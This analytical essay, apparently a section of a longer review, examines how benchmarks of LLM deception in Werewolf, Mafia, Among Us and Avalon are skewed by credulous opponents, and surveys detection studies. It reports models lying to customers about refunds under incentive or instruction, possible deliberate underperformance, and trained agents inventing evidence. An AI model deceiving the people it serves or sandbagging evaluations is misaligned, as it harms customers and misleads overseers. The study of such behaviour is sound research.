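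Base models don't reliably answer questionnaires, so every version of the model should read the game as plain text ending in a phrase such as "Player 4's secret role is". The experimenter would compare the probabilities of "werewolf" and "villager" as the next word, before and after an accusation. Unlike Yang and colleagues' seven-point scale, this method would also produce probabilities that could be compared with Bayes' rule.

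Repetition could distort the result, because a base model may assign a higher probability to "werewolf" once the transcript contains "Player 4 is a werewolf", regardless of who said it. To control for this, the same accusation should come from a seer whom everyone has reason to believe in one copy of the transcript and from a known wolf in another. A model that only repeats words would respond equally to both, while one that takes the source into account would respond much more to the seer. If assistant training makes models more charitable, later versions should believe accusers of unknown loyalty more than the base model does, and more than the accusers' reliability warrants.

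The experimenter would also have to measure how well each version tells wolves from villagers before the accusation. Assistant training might increase both that ability and credulity, and a win rate would show only the net effect.

The experimenter could run two further tests on the assistant versions. A test for deference would present the same accusation once as a line in the transcript and once as the user's own opinion. A test for conflict avoidance would have the same villagers rate every player privately and then vote, openly in some games and by secret ballot in others. The whole experiment would need several model families, because Mistral and Gemma changed in opposite directions when trained as assistants.

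## How much of a model deceiver's success comes from weak opponents?

Whatever makes model villagers easy to fool also affects the scores of the models that fool them. Researchers have mostly measured deceptive skill by counting a deceiver's wins, sometimes adjusting for its opponents. To judge those scores, we need to know how much they change when the same deceiver plays different opponents.

### The same killer among different listeners

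*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) is an early attempt to infer deceptive skill from game results. Players are locked in a house, and the innocent ones search for a key while a killer tries to murder them. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement, then vote on whom to banish. Four OpenAI models of increasing ability each played the killer against innocent players run by each of the four models. The table shows how often the group banished the killer, over 50 or 100 games per pairing.

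| Innocents | GPT-3 Ada as killer | GPT-3 Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared the killers two at a time against the same innocents, which makes the comparison fair. The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons, which O'Gara took as evidence that more capable models are better at deceiving. But 16 of those 18 comparisons were between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and one of the two GPT-3 models. When the killers were the two GPT-3 models, or GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the more advanced one did better in only two of eight comparisons, so the result reflects a single jump between generations more than a steady trend.

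Changing which model played the innocents affected how often the group banished the killer almost as much as changing which model played the killer. The average banishment rate ranged from 30% to 57% depending on the innocents' model, and from 29% to 61% depending on the killer's. The group banished a GPT-3.5 killer in 12–14% of games when the innocents were GPT-3 models, and in 43–46% when they were newer models.

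A killer can also escape the vote without persuading anyone. When GPT-3.5 played every role, the group banished the killer in 43% of games with discussion and 32% of games without it. Discussion hurt the killer on balance, because witnesses could tell the other players what they had seen.

Eyewitnesses' votes are better evidence of deception, because eyewitnesses already know who the killer is before any discussion. When GPT-3 Curie played every role, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses voted correctly every time, even though GPT-3.5 was harder to banish as the killer. Much of the success of the lies told to Curie was probably due to Curie's weakness as a listener.

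### Ratings that allow for the opposition

A win over strong opponents should count for more than a win over weak ones. The Elo system, developed for chess, builds this into a player's rating. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso applied it to 2,054 games of their text version of Among Us, filling the seven seats at random from 18 models. Each model has a deception rating, earned as an impostor, and a detection rating, earned as a crewmate. Both start at 1500. An impostor's expected win rate is

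E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

where I is the impostor's deception rating and C is the average detection rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

An impostor that faces equally rated crewmates should win half its games, and it gains 16 points for each win. If the crewmates' ratings are 200 points lower, its expected win rate rises to 76%, but it gains only 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a defeat. The rating therefore adjusts for weaker opponents, unlike a plain win rate, which would rise even though the impostor has not become a better liar.

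Elo can only correct for differences within the pool, however. Suppose every model became 200 points worse at detection. Impostors would win more, and the average deception rating would eventually rise by 200 points relative to the average detection rating. The same thing would happen if every model became 200 points better at deceiving. The ratings depend only on who beats whom, so they can't measure a weakness that all the crewmates share.

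Weak opponents are less of a problem for Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's main finding, because it compares models with one another. Models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were no better than those of smaller or older models. All the impostors faced the same random mix of crewmates, so weak crews can't explain why some impostors outranked others.

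Team size may explain part of the contrast between deceiving and detecting. An impostor makes up half of its team, while a crewmate makes up a fifth. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model 400 points better than all the rest at both jobs would raise an impostor team by 200 points and a crew by only 80. It would win 76% of its games as an impostor but 61% as a crewmate, so its deception rating would rise far more than its detection rating even though it was equally good at both. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 70B did better as an impostor and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. This suggests that the better deceiver is not always the better detector, though it is only one pair of models.

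Among Us ratings also measure things other than lying and catching liars. In the game records that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso analysed, 77% of the actions were not speech. A crew can win by doing its tasks quickly, without suspecting anybody, or lose by wandering around the ship until the 50-step limit runs out. Such a loss raises the impostors' deception ratings even though they may not have fooled anyone. Applying O'Gara's control would mean having the same models play without meetings, and the difference in win rates would show how much the talking contributed.

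### Replacing one player at a time

Mini-Mafia has no tasks, map or time limit, so the result depends almost entirely on what three players say and how they vote. Costa and Vicente ran 100 games for each of 140 combinations of ten models. In many of these combinations, one model played two of the roles while each of the ten took the third in turn. With Grok 3 Mini as both mafioso and detective, the mafia won 8 games out of 100 when the villager was also Grok 3 Mini, and 56 out of 100 when the villager was Claude Sonnet 4.

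Costa and Vicente published results for five such fixed pairs, so we can compare the three seats. The table shows the mafia's win rate, averaged over the five pairs, when the best and the worst of the ten models fill the remaining seat.

| Seat that changes | Lowest mafia win rate | Highest mafia win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso | 20% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 40% (DeepSeek V3.1) | 20 points |
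| Villager | 16% (Grok 3 Mini) | 46% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 29 points |
| Detective | 26% (GPT-5 Mini) | 77% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51 points |

Each honest player mattered more to the mafioso's success than the mafioso did. The difference for the detective comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B, which kept its role secret throughout 70% of its games as detective. Without Llama, that difference falls to 24 points, which is still larger than the mafioso's. When the detective stays silent, the mafioso doesn't need a credulous villager, because the villager has heard no claims worth doubting.

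Villagers make different kinds of mistakes in the printed games. In one game, a detective played by Mistral 7B never reveals its role and refers to itself by name in the third person. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, misreads this as the detective distancing itself from its own identity and votes against it, though the mafioso did nothing to cause the mistake.

In another game, the mafioso is correctly accused and responds by claiming to be the detective and to have checked the villager and found her innocent. The villager, played by DeepSeek V3.1, knows that she is innocent and takes this as confirmation of the whole story. But only three players are left, so the mafioso already knew that she wasn't mafia, and its correct result was no evidence that it was the detective. The villager was credulous, though the mafioso also chose its lie well.

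### Where the formula comes from

Costa and Vicente's formula, logit(p) = v × (m − d), separates the three contributions. They derive it from a few assumptions. The result should depend on the villager's sensitivity, v, and on the gap between the mafioso's skill and the detective's, x = m − d. If the two are equally convincing, the villager should vote at random. A villager with no sensitivity should also vote at random, whatever the gap. The simplest smooth formula that could satisfy these conditions, with terms up to the second order, is

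logit(p) = a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

A random vote means p = 1/2, and the logit of 1/2 is zero. The right-hand side must therefore be zero whenever x is zero, for every value of v, which rules out a, b and e. It must also be zero whenever v is zero, for every value of x, which rules out c and h. Only gvx remains, and a suitable choice of units absorbs g.

The formula predicts results quite well. Costa and Vicente repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for predicting 50% every time. The largest errors came at high predicted win rates for the mafia, where the second-order approximation is weakest. These are also the scores we most want to check for inflation.

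The estimated skills, like Elo ratings, are only relative. Adding the same number to every m and every d leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Costa and Vicente set the average mafioso's skill to zero. A positive m means that a model deceives better than the average of the ten models, which might all be poor liars. The deceivers' scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced a prompt of about 800 words with one of 12, the new scores correlated at only 0.5 with the old ones.

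### The arithmetic of inflation

A villager with a low v pays little attention to which speaker makes the better case. A mafioso that is one point less convincing than the detective wins 18% of its games against a villager with v = 1.5 and 45% against one with v = 0.2. This is the inflation that critics of self-play worry about. But if the mafioso is one point more convincing, the same change in v lowers its win rate from 82% to 55%. Poor discrimination moves every win rate toward 50%, so weak deceivers look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

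An insensitive villager also makes deceivers harder to rank. The two mafiosi differ by 64 percentage points against the sensitive villager, so a few games would usually be enough to tell them apart. They differ by 10 points against the insensitive one, and each would have to play about 200 games before that difference was twice its standard error.

In Mini-Mafia, the villager normally hears two incompatible claims: the detective accuses the mafioso, and the mafioso denies it or accuses the detective. If a credulous villager overtrusts both speakers equally, the errors cancel out and credulity favours neither side.

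The effect of speaking order fits this account. The mafia won 41% of games in which the mafioso spoke last, compared with 35% overall. Detectives gained about as much from speaking last, roughly seven percentage points. These villagers seem to have been easy to sway, whether the speaker was a truthful detective or a lying mafioso.

That balance disappears when only the deceiver makes a claim. The wolves may have killed the seer, or the detective may have said nothing. We can represent the resulting advantage by adding a constant, k, to the formula:

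logit(p) = v × (m − d) + k

This is an extension, and nobody has estimated k for credulity. Costa and Vicente use a constant in the same way to represent models' slightly greater trust in a player called Bob than in one called Diana. The value of 1 in the table is invented to show the pattern.

| Mafioso's advantage, m − d | Discerning villager (v = 1.5) | Undiscerning villager (v = 0.2) | Discerning villager that gives the mafioso too much credit (v = 1.5, k = 1) |
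|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 45% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| +1 | 82% | 55% | 92% |

One-sided credulity raises every deceiver's score but preserves their ranking and leaves wide gaps between them. Researchers can therefore use credulous listeners to compare how well two models lie, as long as both models face the same ones, but not to judge whether a model lies well enough to be dangerous. Undiscerning listeners make both measurements unreliable.

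### Changing only the listener's trust

A customer-service experiment comes close to testing one-sided credulity directly. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as agents for companies that would rather not give customers what they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, a neutral question checked that the model knew what the customer was entitled to, so a false denial couldn't be an honest mistake. The agent had only a business incentive to deny the claim in some conversations and explicit instructions to lie in others.

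Another model played the customer, starting with low, medium or high trust in the agent. The customer could look up the company's policy at any level of trust, but greater trust made it less likely to check. In most types of case, a lie succeeded if the customer didn't detect it and the company kept what it owed.

The customer's trust hardly affected how often the agents lied. Across all 18 models, the rate stayed at 24–25% with only an incentive and about 69% with instructions. For success rates, the experimenters focused on the 11 models that had lied in at least a fifth of the low-trust cases with only an incentive. These models' lies succeeded 18% of the time with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. Under instructions, the rates were 5% and 43%. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, lied in 91% of instructed cases at every level of trust, but its lies succeeded 5% of the time with low-trust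 customers and 74% with high-trust ones.

A benchmark that reported only successful lies would have rated the same agents several times better at deceiving when their customers were more trusting. In the formula, the increase from 18% to 58% corresponds to a k of about 1.8, and the increase from 5% to 43% corresponds to a k of about 2.7. Both are larger than the invented constant of 1, but they compare very distrustful listeners with very trusting ones, a bigger change than most benchmarks would involve.

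Some of this increase was inevitable because the experimenters defined trust partly as reluctance to check. The steady rate of lying is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. It shows that lies can become much more successful without becoming more frequent, although the lies may not have been equally clever at each level of trust. The customer had a written policy to consult, while a villager in Werewolf rarely has such conclusive evidence, so the effect of trust there could be larger or smaller.

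### Wolves and villagers on the leaderboards

Some public leaderboards make it easier than others to separate a deceiver's skill from its opponents' weakness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on 210 games of Werewolf run by the French startup Foaster.ai. In each game, one model played both wolves and another played the four villagers, who included a seer and a witch. Each of the seven models played against every other. Foaster rated the models separately as wolves and as villagers, and recorded "manipulation success", which is how often the village eliminated an innocent player instead of a wolf.

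| Model | Rating as wolf | Rating as villager | Innocent eliminated on day 1 when the model played the wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | 93% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 | 1239 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | 14% |

The rates in the last column should be compared with chance. If the wolves kill one villager on the first night, three of the five survivors are innocent, so choosing a player at random would eliminate an innocent 60% of the time. If the witch saves the victim, the figure is 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "manipulation success" of 60% is therefore no better than chance, and five other models did worse because their wolves gave themselves away.

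GPT-5 is the exception, as there is good evidence that it deceived better than the other six models. Villagers facing its wolves eliminated an innocent player 93% of the time, which is more often than if they had guessed, so something drew them to the wrong players. The same models caught other wolves more often than chance. It is less clear how well GPT-5 would do against stronger villagers, because it was the best villager in the pool and never played against itself. If Foaster's ratings work like those in Among Us, GPT-5's wolves should beat the average of their six opponents 85% of the time but a village of GPT-5s only 55% of the time.

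The models' ratings are on average 98 points higher as villagers than as wolves, possibly because the villagers have the seer and the witch. Five of the seven models have a higher rating as villagers, which looks like the reverse of the Among Us result. After subtracting the average gap, three models lean towards detecting, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 lean towards deceiving, and the other two are fairly balanced. Judging by the win percentages, each model played only 60 games, about 30 in each role, so small differences mean little.

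In one of Foaster's games, a wolf got away with a lie that should have exposed it. With four players left, the wolf thanked the witch for saving it the night before. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the witch, had saved someone else, so it had proof that the wolf was lying. It nevertheless confirmed the story, declared the wolf innocent and concluded that an innocent player must be a wolf, and the village lost.

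Kaggle's Game Arena, to which Google DeepMind added Werewolf, provides less evidence. The leaderboard of 22 January 2026 that Kelly presents gives each model a single "equilibrium rating" and an average cost per game. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in Werewolf, as they did in the platform's other games. We can't tell from a single rating whether they led by lying well, catching liars or both.

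Opponents can be weak for reasons unrelated to judgement. In Mini-Mafia, if a model's vote doesn't follow the required format, the program casts a random vote for it. These random votes make the villager look less discerning and move the mafioso's score towards what a coin toss would give.

Current models may be tougher opponents than the ones used to produce most of these ratings. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had a range of models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more elaborate, in which the good team must execute a hidden Demon. Patel describes evil teams bluffing together inventively and good teams reasoning together to expose them, although the models still had trouble with long-term strategy. These observations come from particular games, but they suggest that a deceiver's rating from 2025 might not hold against different opponents.

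### Deceivers that hold back

Weak opponents can inflate a deceiver's apparent skill, but training that makes a model reluctant to deceive can hide some of its skill. In the customer-service experiment, GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored cases, even when explicitly told to, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B lied in more than 90%, though it is not more capable than either. Refusing to cheat a customer is different from refusing to bluff in a game, but even a slight reluctance to deceive could make a model play a wolf below its ability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso distinguish a model's ability to deceive from its willingness, and acknowledge that a model might deliberately underperform in their game.

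A model's first attempts at social games also seem to be a poor guide to how well it could learn to play them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three such games, using examples of play and then reinforcement learning on the results. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma 3 27B rose from 33% to 81%. On three games it hadn't practised, the rate rose from 39% to 54%. Better prompting added only about six points. These wins depend on cooperation and deduction as well as deceit, and some of the improvement may come from learning Gemma's particular weaknesses.

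The two errors can give very different deceivers almost the same score. For example, one mafioso might be a point less convincing than the detective even at full effort. Another might be a point more convincing than the detective at full effort, but have training that makes it a point and a half less convincing. Against the undiscerning villager (v = 0.2), they win 45% and 48% of their games, respectively. At full effort against the discerning villager (v = 1.5), they would win 18% and 82%. The benchmark therefore overstates the first mafioso's win rate by 27 percentage points and understates the second's by 34.

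## Would the same deceptions get past people or better detectors?

Researchers can test whether a deceiver's score is inflated by keeping the deceiver and changing its judges. They have used human players, models that only read the transcripts, and players trained to find deceivers. A deceiver that won because its opponents were weak should do worse against these judges.

### Are model mafiosi harder to spot than human ones?

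*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared model deceivers with human ones by giving transcripts of both to the same judge. Ten copies of GPT-4o played each of 35 games of Mafia, with two mafiosi per game. The human transcripts came from 28 games between people recruited online by other researchers. The judge, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day, without the roles of eliminated players, and named the two players it thought were mafia. It got at least one right in 52.3% of its readings of model games and 58.6% of its readings of human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people.

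Part of the gap comes from game size. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so two random guesses would hit a mafioso 40.3% of the time, against 37.8% in the other games. Subtracting these chance rates cuts the gap from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8. The detector also read each game once for each in-game day, so its 198 readings come from only 63 games. Even if the readings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points.

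| Transcript up to | Model games with at least one mafioso found | Human games with at least one mafioso found |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

On day four the order reverses, though few games lasted that long.

The models' transcripts are also much longer than the people's. The models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's six, or roughly 29,500 words per game compared with 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the length didn't overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy rose with each extra day of text. But some of that rise doesn't depend on reading the conversation. The mafia never kills its own members at night, so by the third day the detector can rule out two victims, which raises the success rate of a blind guess from 38%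 to 46%. The rest of the rise shows that more days help, but not how well the detector would have done if GPT-4o's players had been as brief as the people. Shortening the models' messages and rerunning the detector would test that.

A larger problem is that the detector reads everybody's votes and accusations, not just what the mafia said. In one printed example, it suspects an innocent player, Ronny, partly because several others had voted against him. If the bystanders suspect the wrong people, their mistakes can mislead the detector too, so using the detector as the judge doesn't remove the effect of weak opponents. The detector is also a language model and may have the same blind spots as the players. The results suggest that GPT-4o's mafiosi didn't give themselves away as plainly as GPT-4.1's wolves did in Mittal's games, but don't establish that models deceive better than people.

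### When people join the game

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, put people and models in the same game. A separate program, the Thinker, trained on 18,800 recorded human games, chose each model player's moves and determined what a language model would say. In nine-player games among models, wolves played by two of these systems won 78% and 81% of the time. When one person joined eight copies of one of these systems, the systems' wolves won 65% and 63%, respectively. People often found the wolves suspicious, for example because they all voted for the same player.

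The human player can't account for all of that drop. One vote in nine seldom decides a game, and people on the honest side won 35% of the time, about as often as the models did. Wu and colleagues had also removed ordinary GPT-4 from the pool. They attribute the highest wolf win rates to that model, which was slow to vote against suspects or use its special abilities on them. The wolves may therefore have won less often mainly because they no longer faced a weak opponent.

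The weaker systems were left out of the games with people because wolves that revealed their own identity spoiled the game. GPT-3.5's wolves were especially prone to this, yet they won 53% to 57% of the time in games among models, although some of their partners ran on better systems. This is some of the clearest evidence that model opponents let bad liars win.

Wu and colleagues also tested people and models on the same human deceivers by asking each model to vote from a villager's position in 300 recorded human games. The human villagers had voted for wolves more accurately than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, and the Thinker came closest to them. The GPT models tended to become less accurate as the days went on, while the Thinker became more accurate, which suggests that the GPT models had trouble using a long record.

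People did less well in other mixed games. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) placed one copy of Llama 3.1 8B in each of 21 Mafia games with people, who knew that one player was a model but not which. The model won about as often as the people did, both as a mafioso and as a bystander, so this small model wasn't unusually easy for people to beat when it was the deceiver. But 21 games are too few to detect a modest difference, and a mafioso's result depends partly on its human partner. An earlier system, described in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023), did much worse as a wolf. It won 29% of its games in that role when playing with four people, compared with 52% for the people, though it did about as well as they did as a villager.

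People also seem better than models at a related task. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which players try to tell humans from AIs imitating them. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-27B read the transcripts and did better than chance, but well below the human players. Many of the setups barely beat labelling everyone human. Mistaking an AI for a person is different from mistaking a wolf for a villager, but both involve believing a player's false identity.

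### What gives a model wolf away?

A better detector can work only if deceptive players' statements differ from honest players' statements. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Its main comparison covers only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers, who made 3,185 public statements in total, because seers and other special roles talk about different things from ordinary players.

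Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty, slightly more expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. Their apparently greater use of emotional language came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". The difference vanished when Cui and colleagues removed that word from their dictionary.

Human raters found clearer signs. Three people scored 392 statements from 0 to 3 without knowing who had made them. Wolves scored 0.42 points higher for explaining their innocence at excessive length and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. They also talked about themselves more.

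Five models then tried to tell from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. Each saw two labelled examples of wolf speech and two of villager speech, all from the model that had made the statement. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The least accurate, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, attributed about 70% of the statements to villagers, although half came from wolves. Without examples, it attributed 90% to villagers. The wolves it missed used more aggressive language than those it caught, which perhaps made them sound more like villagers.

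These clues don't necessarily come from lying, because either role can make true or false statements and nobody checked which were true. Cui and colleagues therefore also asked six models to write the same villager's turn under different instructions. When told that they were wolves but should speak as ordinary villagers, the models used more words expressing certainty than when told that they were villagers. So the wolf role can leave a trace in a model's wording even when the model tries to hide it. There is no matching set of human games, so it is unclear whether people leave fewer traces.

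An ordinary villager can't easily use this information because it doesn't receive labelled examples of how each opponent talks as a wolf, and the average differences are small. A detector tuned to a particular model's habits could do better, at least until that model learns to avoid them.

### A detector with nothing else to do

In *AVCORP* (2026), Saad, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the job of detection. They used a simplified Avalon with three good players, two evil players, and no Merlin or Assassin. One good player, the Investigator, reads the public record and what the other four said, then names the players it believes are evil. A game counts as solved only if the Investigator's final answer contains both evil players and nobody else. Picking two of the other four at random would solve one game in six.

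Of 25 games, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With so few games, a lead of two could easily be due to chance. A detector can do better than one in six using the quest results without the conversation. Across all 250 games in the collection, choosing at random among the pairs that fit the quest results would be right about 32% of the time, or 8 games in 25. All four models did better than that, though DeepSeek did so by only four games.

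Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on written examples of an Investigator's reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards included points for naming the right players and for suspecting evil players more than good ones. The best version solved 18 games, compared with 12 before training. Three runs of a similar version solved between 15 and 17, so the improvement was not due to one lucky run.

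They also tried the detectors on 20 recorded games of Avalon between six people. In these games, the Investigator had to find two evil players among five, so a random pair would be right one time in ten. The table compares the untrained model and the best trained version, both using the same prompt, with the larger models. The last two columns, calculated from the published results, cover every round, not just the final answer.

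| Detector | Games | Solved | Evil players suspected | Good players suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Model-written | 12 of 25 | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Model-written | 18 of 25 | 80% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Model-written | 18 of 25 | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model-written | 16 of 25 | 70% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model-written | 14 of 25 | 63% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Model-written | 12 of 25 | 62% | 36% |
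| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Human | 4 of 20 | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Human | 7 of 20 | 64% | 38% |

Before training, Qwen was too trusting and poor at telling good players from evil ones. In the model-written games, it did not suspect about 76% of players, although only half were good. Training removed nearly all of its bias toward trust and more than doubled the gap between its suspicion of evil players and its suspicion of good ones. But the trained detector wrongly suspected 24% of good players, up from 14%.

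On the human games, training produced smaller gains but raised suspicion of good players by a similar amount to before. Suspicion of evil players rose by 26 percentage points and suspicion of good players by 12, so much of the apparent improvement came from naming more people. The final answers improved less reliably. With a different prompt, the untrained model solved 8 of the 20 human games, one more than the trained detector in the table. The eight fully trained versions solved between 4 and 10.

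One likely reason is that the model-written games are scripted. A program fixed the roles, teams, votes and quest results in advance, and models then wrote dialogue to match. Each speaker had an assigned tactic, and about 86% of these assignments used tactics reserved for one side. For example, only good players were assigned "evidence sharing", and only evil players were assigned "cherry-picking". A capable deceiver in a real game would share evidence too, to earn trust. Some evil players also had instructions to be clumsy liars. A detector could learn to recognise these styles without becoming much better at detecting deception by people.

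The script also means nobody reacts to the detector. If the Investigator accuses the right player, that player can't invent a new defence, and the other players can't vote the Investigator down. Unlike the detective in Mini-Mafia, the detector never has to persuade anyone.

For these reasons, 18 games out of 25 doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5.5 would catch most deceivers in live play. But it does make it doubtful that older results apply to current models. GPT-4o's honest players did far worse than chance in *The Traitors*, while every current model in this test did better than it could have using the quest results alone. A deceiver that beat GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o might do much worse against today's models, but measuring the difference would require testing the same deceivers against both generations.

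Current models still seem to have trouble with longer games. Together, the four large models solved games that ended after three rounds in 32 of 40 attempts, but games that went to five rounds in only 20 of 40. Longer games contain more evidence, so if anything they should be easier. But each model had its own conclusions from earlier rounds available, and may have held on to an early mistake.

### Giving the deceivers stronger opponents

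Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, varied the opponents in live games of Avalon. Four good players faced two evil ones, without special roles such as Merlin. Each pairing of teams played 20 games. The table shows how often the evil team won.

| Evil team | Good team: DeepSeek-R1 | Good team: o4-mini | Good team: ReCon | Good team: GRAIL |
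|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 65% | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 50% | 75% | 10% |

OpenAI's o4-mini won 75% of its games as evil against one good team and 10% against two others. The choice of opponents can also change which model looks like the better deceiver. o4-mini won more often than DeepSeek-R1 against ReCon but less often against every other good team.

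ReCon, short for recursive contemplation, is a 2023 prompting method meant to make players more sceptical in Avalon. In the version that Saad and colleagues used to write reasoning examples, the model works out who is probably evil, considers what the suspects want it to believe, and then checks whether the evidence is sufficient. In the table, the good team using ReCon with GPT-4.1 lost at least half of its games against every evil team. No good team used GPT-4.1 without ReCon for comparison, so the method may have helped, but not enough. We also can't tell from win rates whether it made good players suspect one another more.

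GRAIL, the system that Rahimirad and colleagues built, also uses GPT-4.1, but a separate probability model estimates each player's role from the teams, votes and quest results, using patterns from more than 100,000 games. The language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns that output into a small adjustment to the estimate, close to zero in the early rounds and larger later, so a persuasive speech can do little to outweigh a player's record.

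Some models fail to keep track of the record even when nobody lies. Suppose that two of five players are evil, and that a team of Alice and Bob fails, followed by a team of Carol and Dave. Each team must have contained one of the two evil players, so the fifth player, Eve, is certainly good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters couldn't work this out. A model that suspects Eve as much as the others has failed to draw a conclusion from public evidence, which is different from being credulous.

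o4-mini's evil team won 75% of its games against four ReCon players, and still won 75% when GRAIL replaced one of them. Its win rate fell to 35% when GRAIL replaced two and 10% when it replaced three. Better detection may not explain the whole drop, because GRAIL also follows a fixed voting rule, approving a team only if every member is more likely good than evil. ReCon might have lost some games by voting badly despite accurate suspicions, as the players in Gao and colleagues' Werewolf experiment often did.

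GRAIL also won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players. A detector that beats model deceivers can therefore also beat some human ones, although novices are easier to beat than experienced players.

### Training a crew to listen

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to play a text version of Among Us, usually with four crewmates and one impostor. Before training, the crew won less than 20% of its games.

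The program asked every crewmate after each message whom it would vote for. Training then raised the probability that the crewmate gave to the true impostor, which taught it to listen. To teach crewmates to speak, it rewarded each message by the change in the others' beliefs:

reward = B after the message − B before it

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the surviving crewmates give to the true impostor. If three crewmates each raise that probability from 30% to 50%, the speaker earns 0.6.

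Crews trained in both ways won about twice as often as crews trained only to win games and finish tasks. Most of the extra improvement came from learning to listen rather than from the speaking reward. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors to beat these crews. After several rounds in which both sides adapted, the crew still won 51% to 56% of its games.

A higher win rate doesn't mean the crew accused fewer innocent players. The speaking reward depends on whether a message leads others to suspect the right person, not on whether it is true. The trained crewmates often made up evidence against the real impostor because it was convincing. A crew that accepts invented evidence is vulnerable whenever the speaker is wrong or lying.

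Some early crews learned to win without judging anyone's honesty. They stayed silent during discussions and voted out whoever spoke, which worked until the impostor learned to stay silent too. To prevent such conventions, Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training.

Crewmates also remained credulous after the training. Those who hadn't seen the killing tended to support other players' claims, and impostors exploited this by accusing an innocent crewmate in the same style as the honest players.
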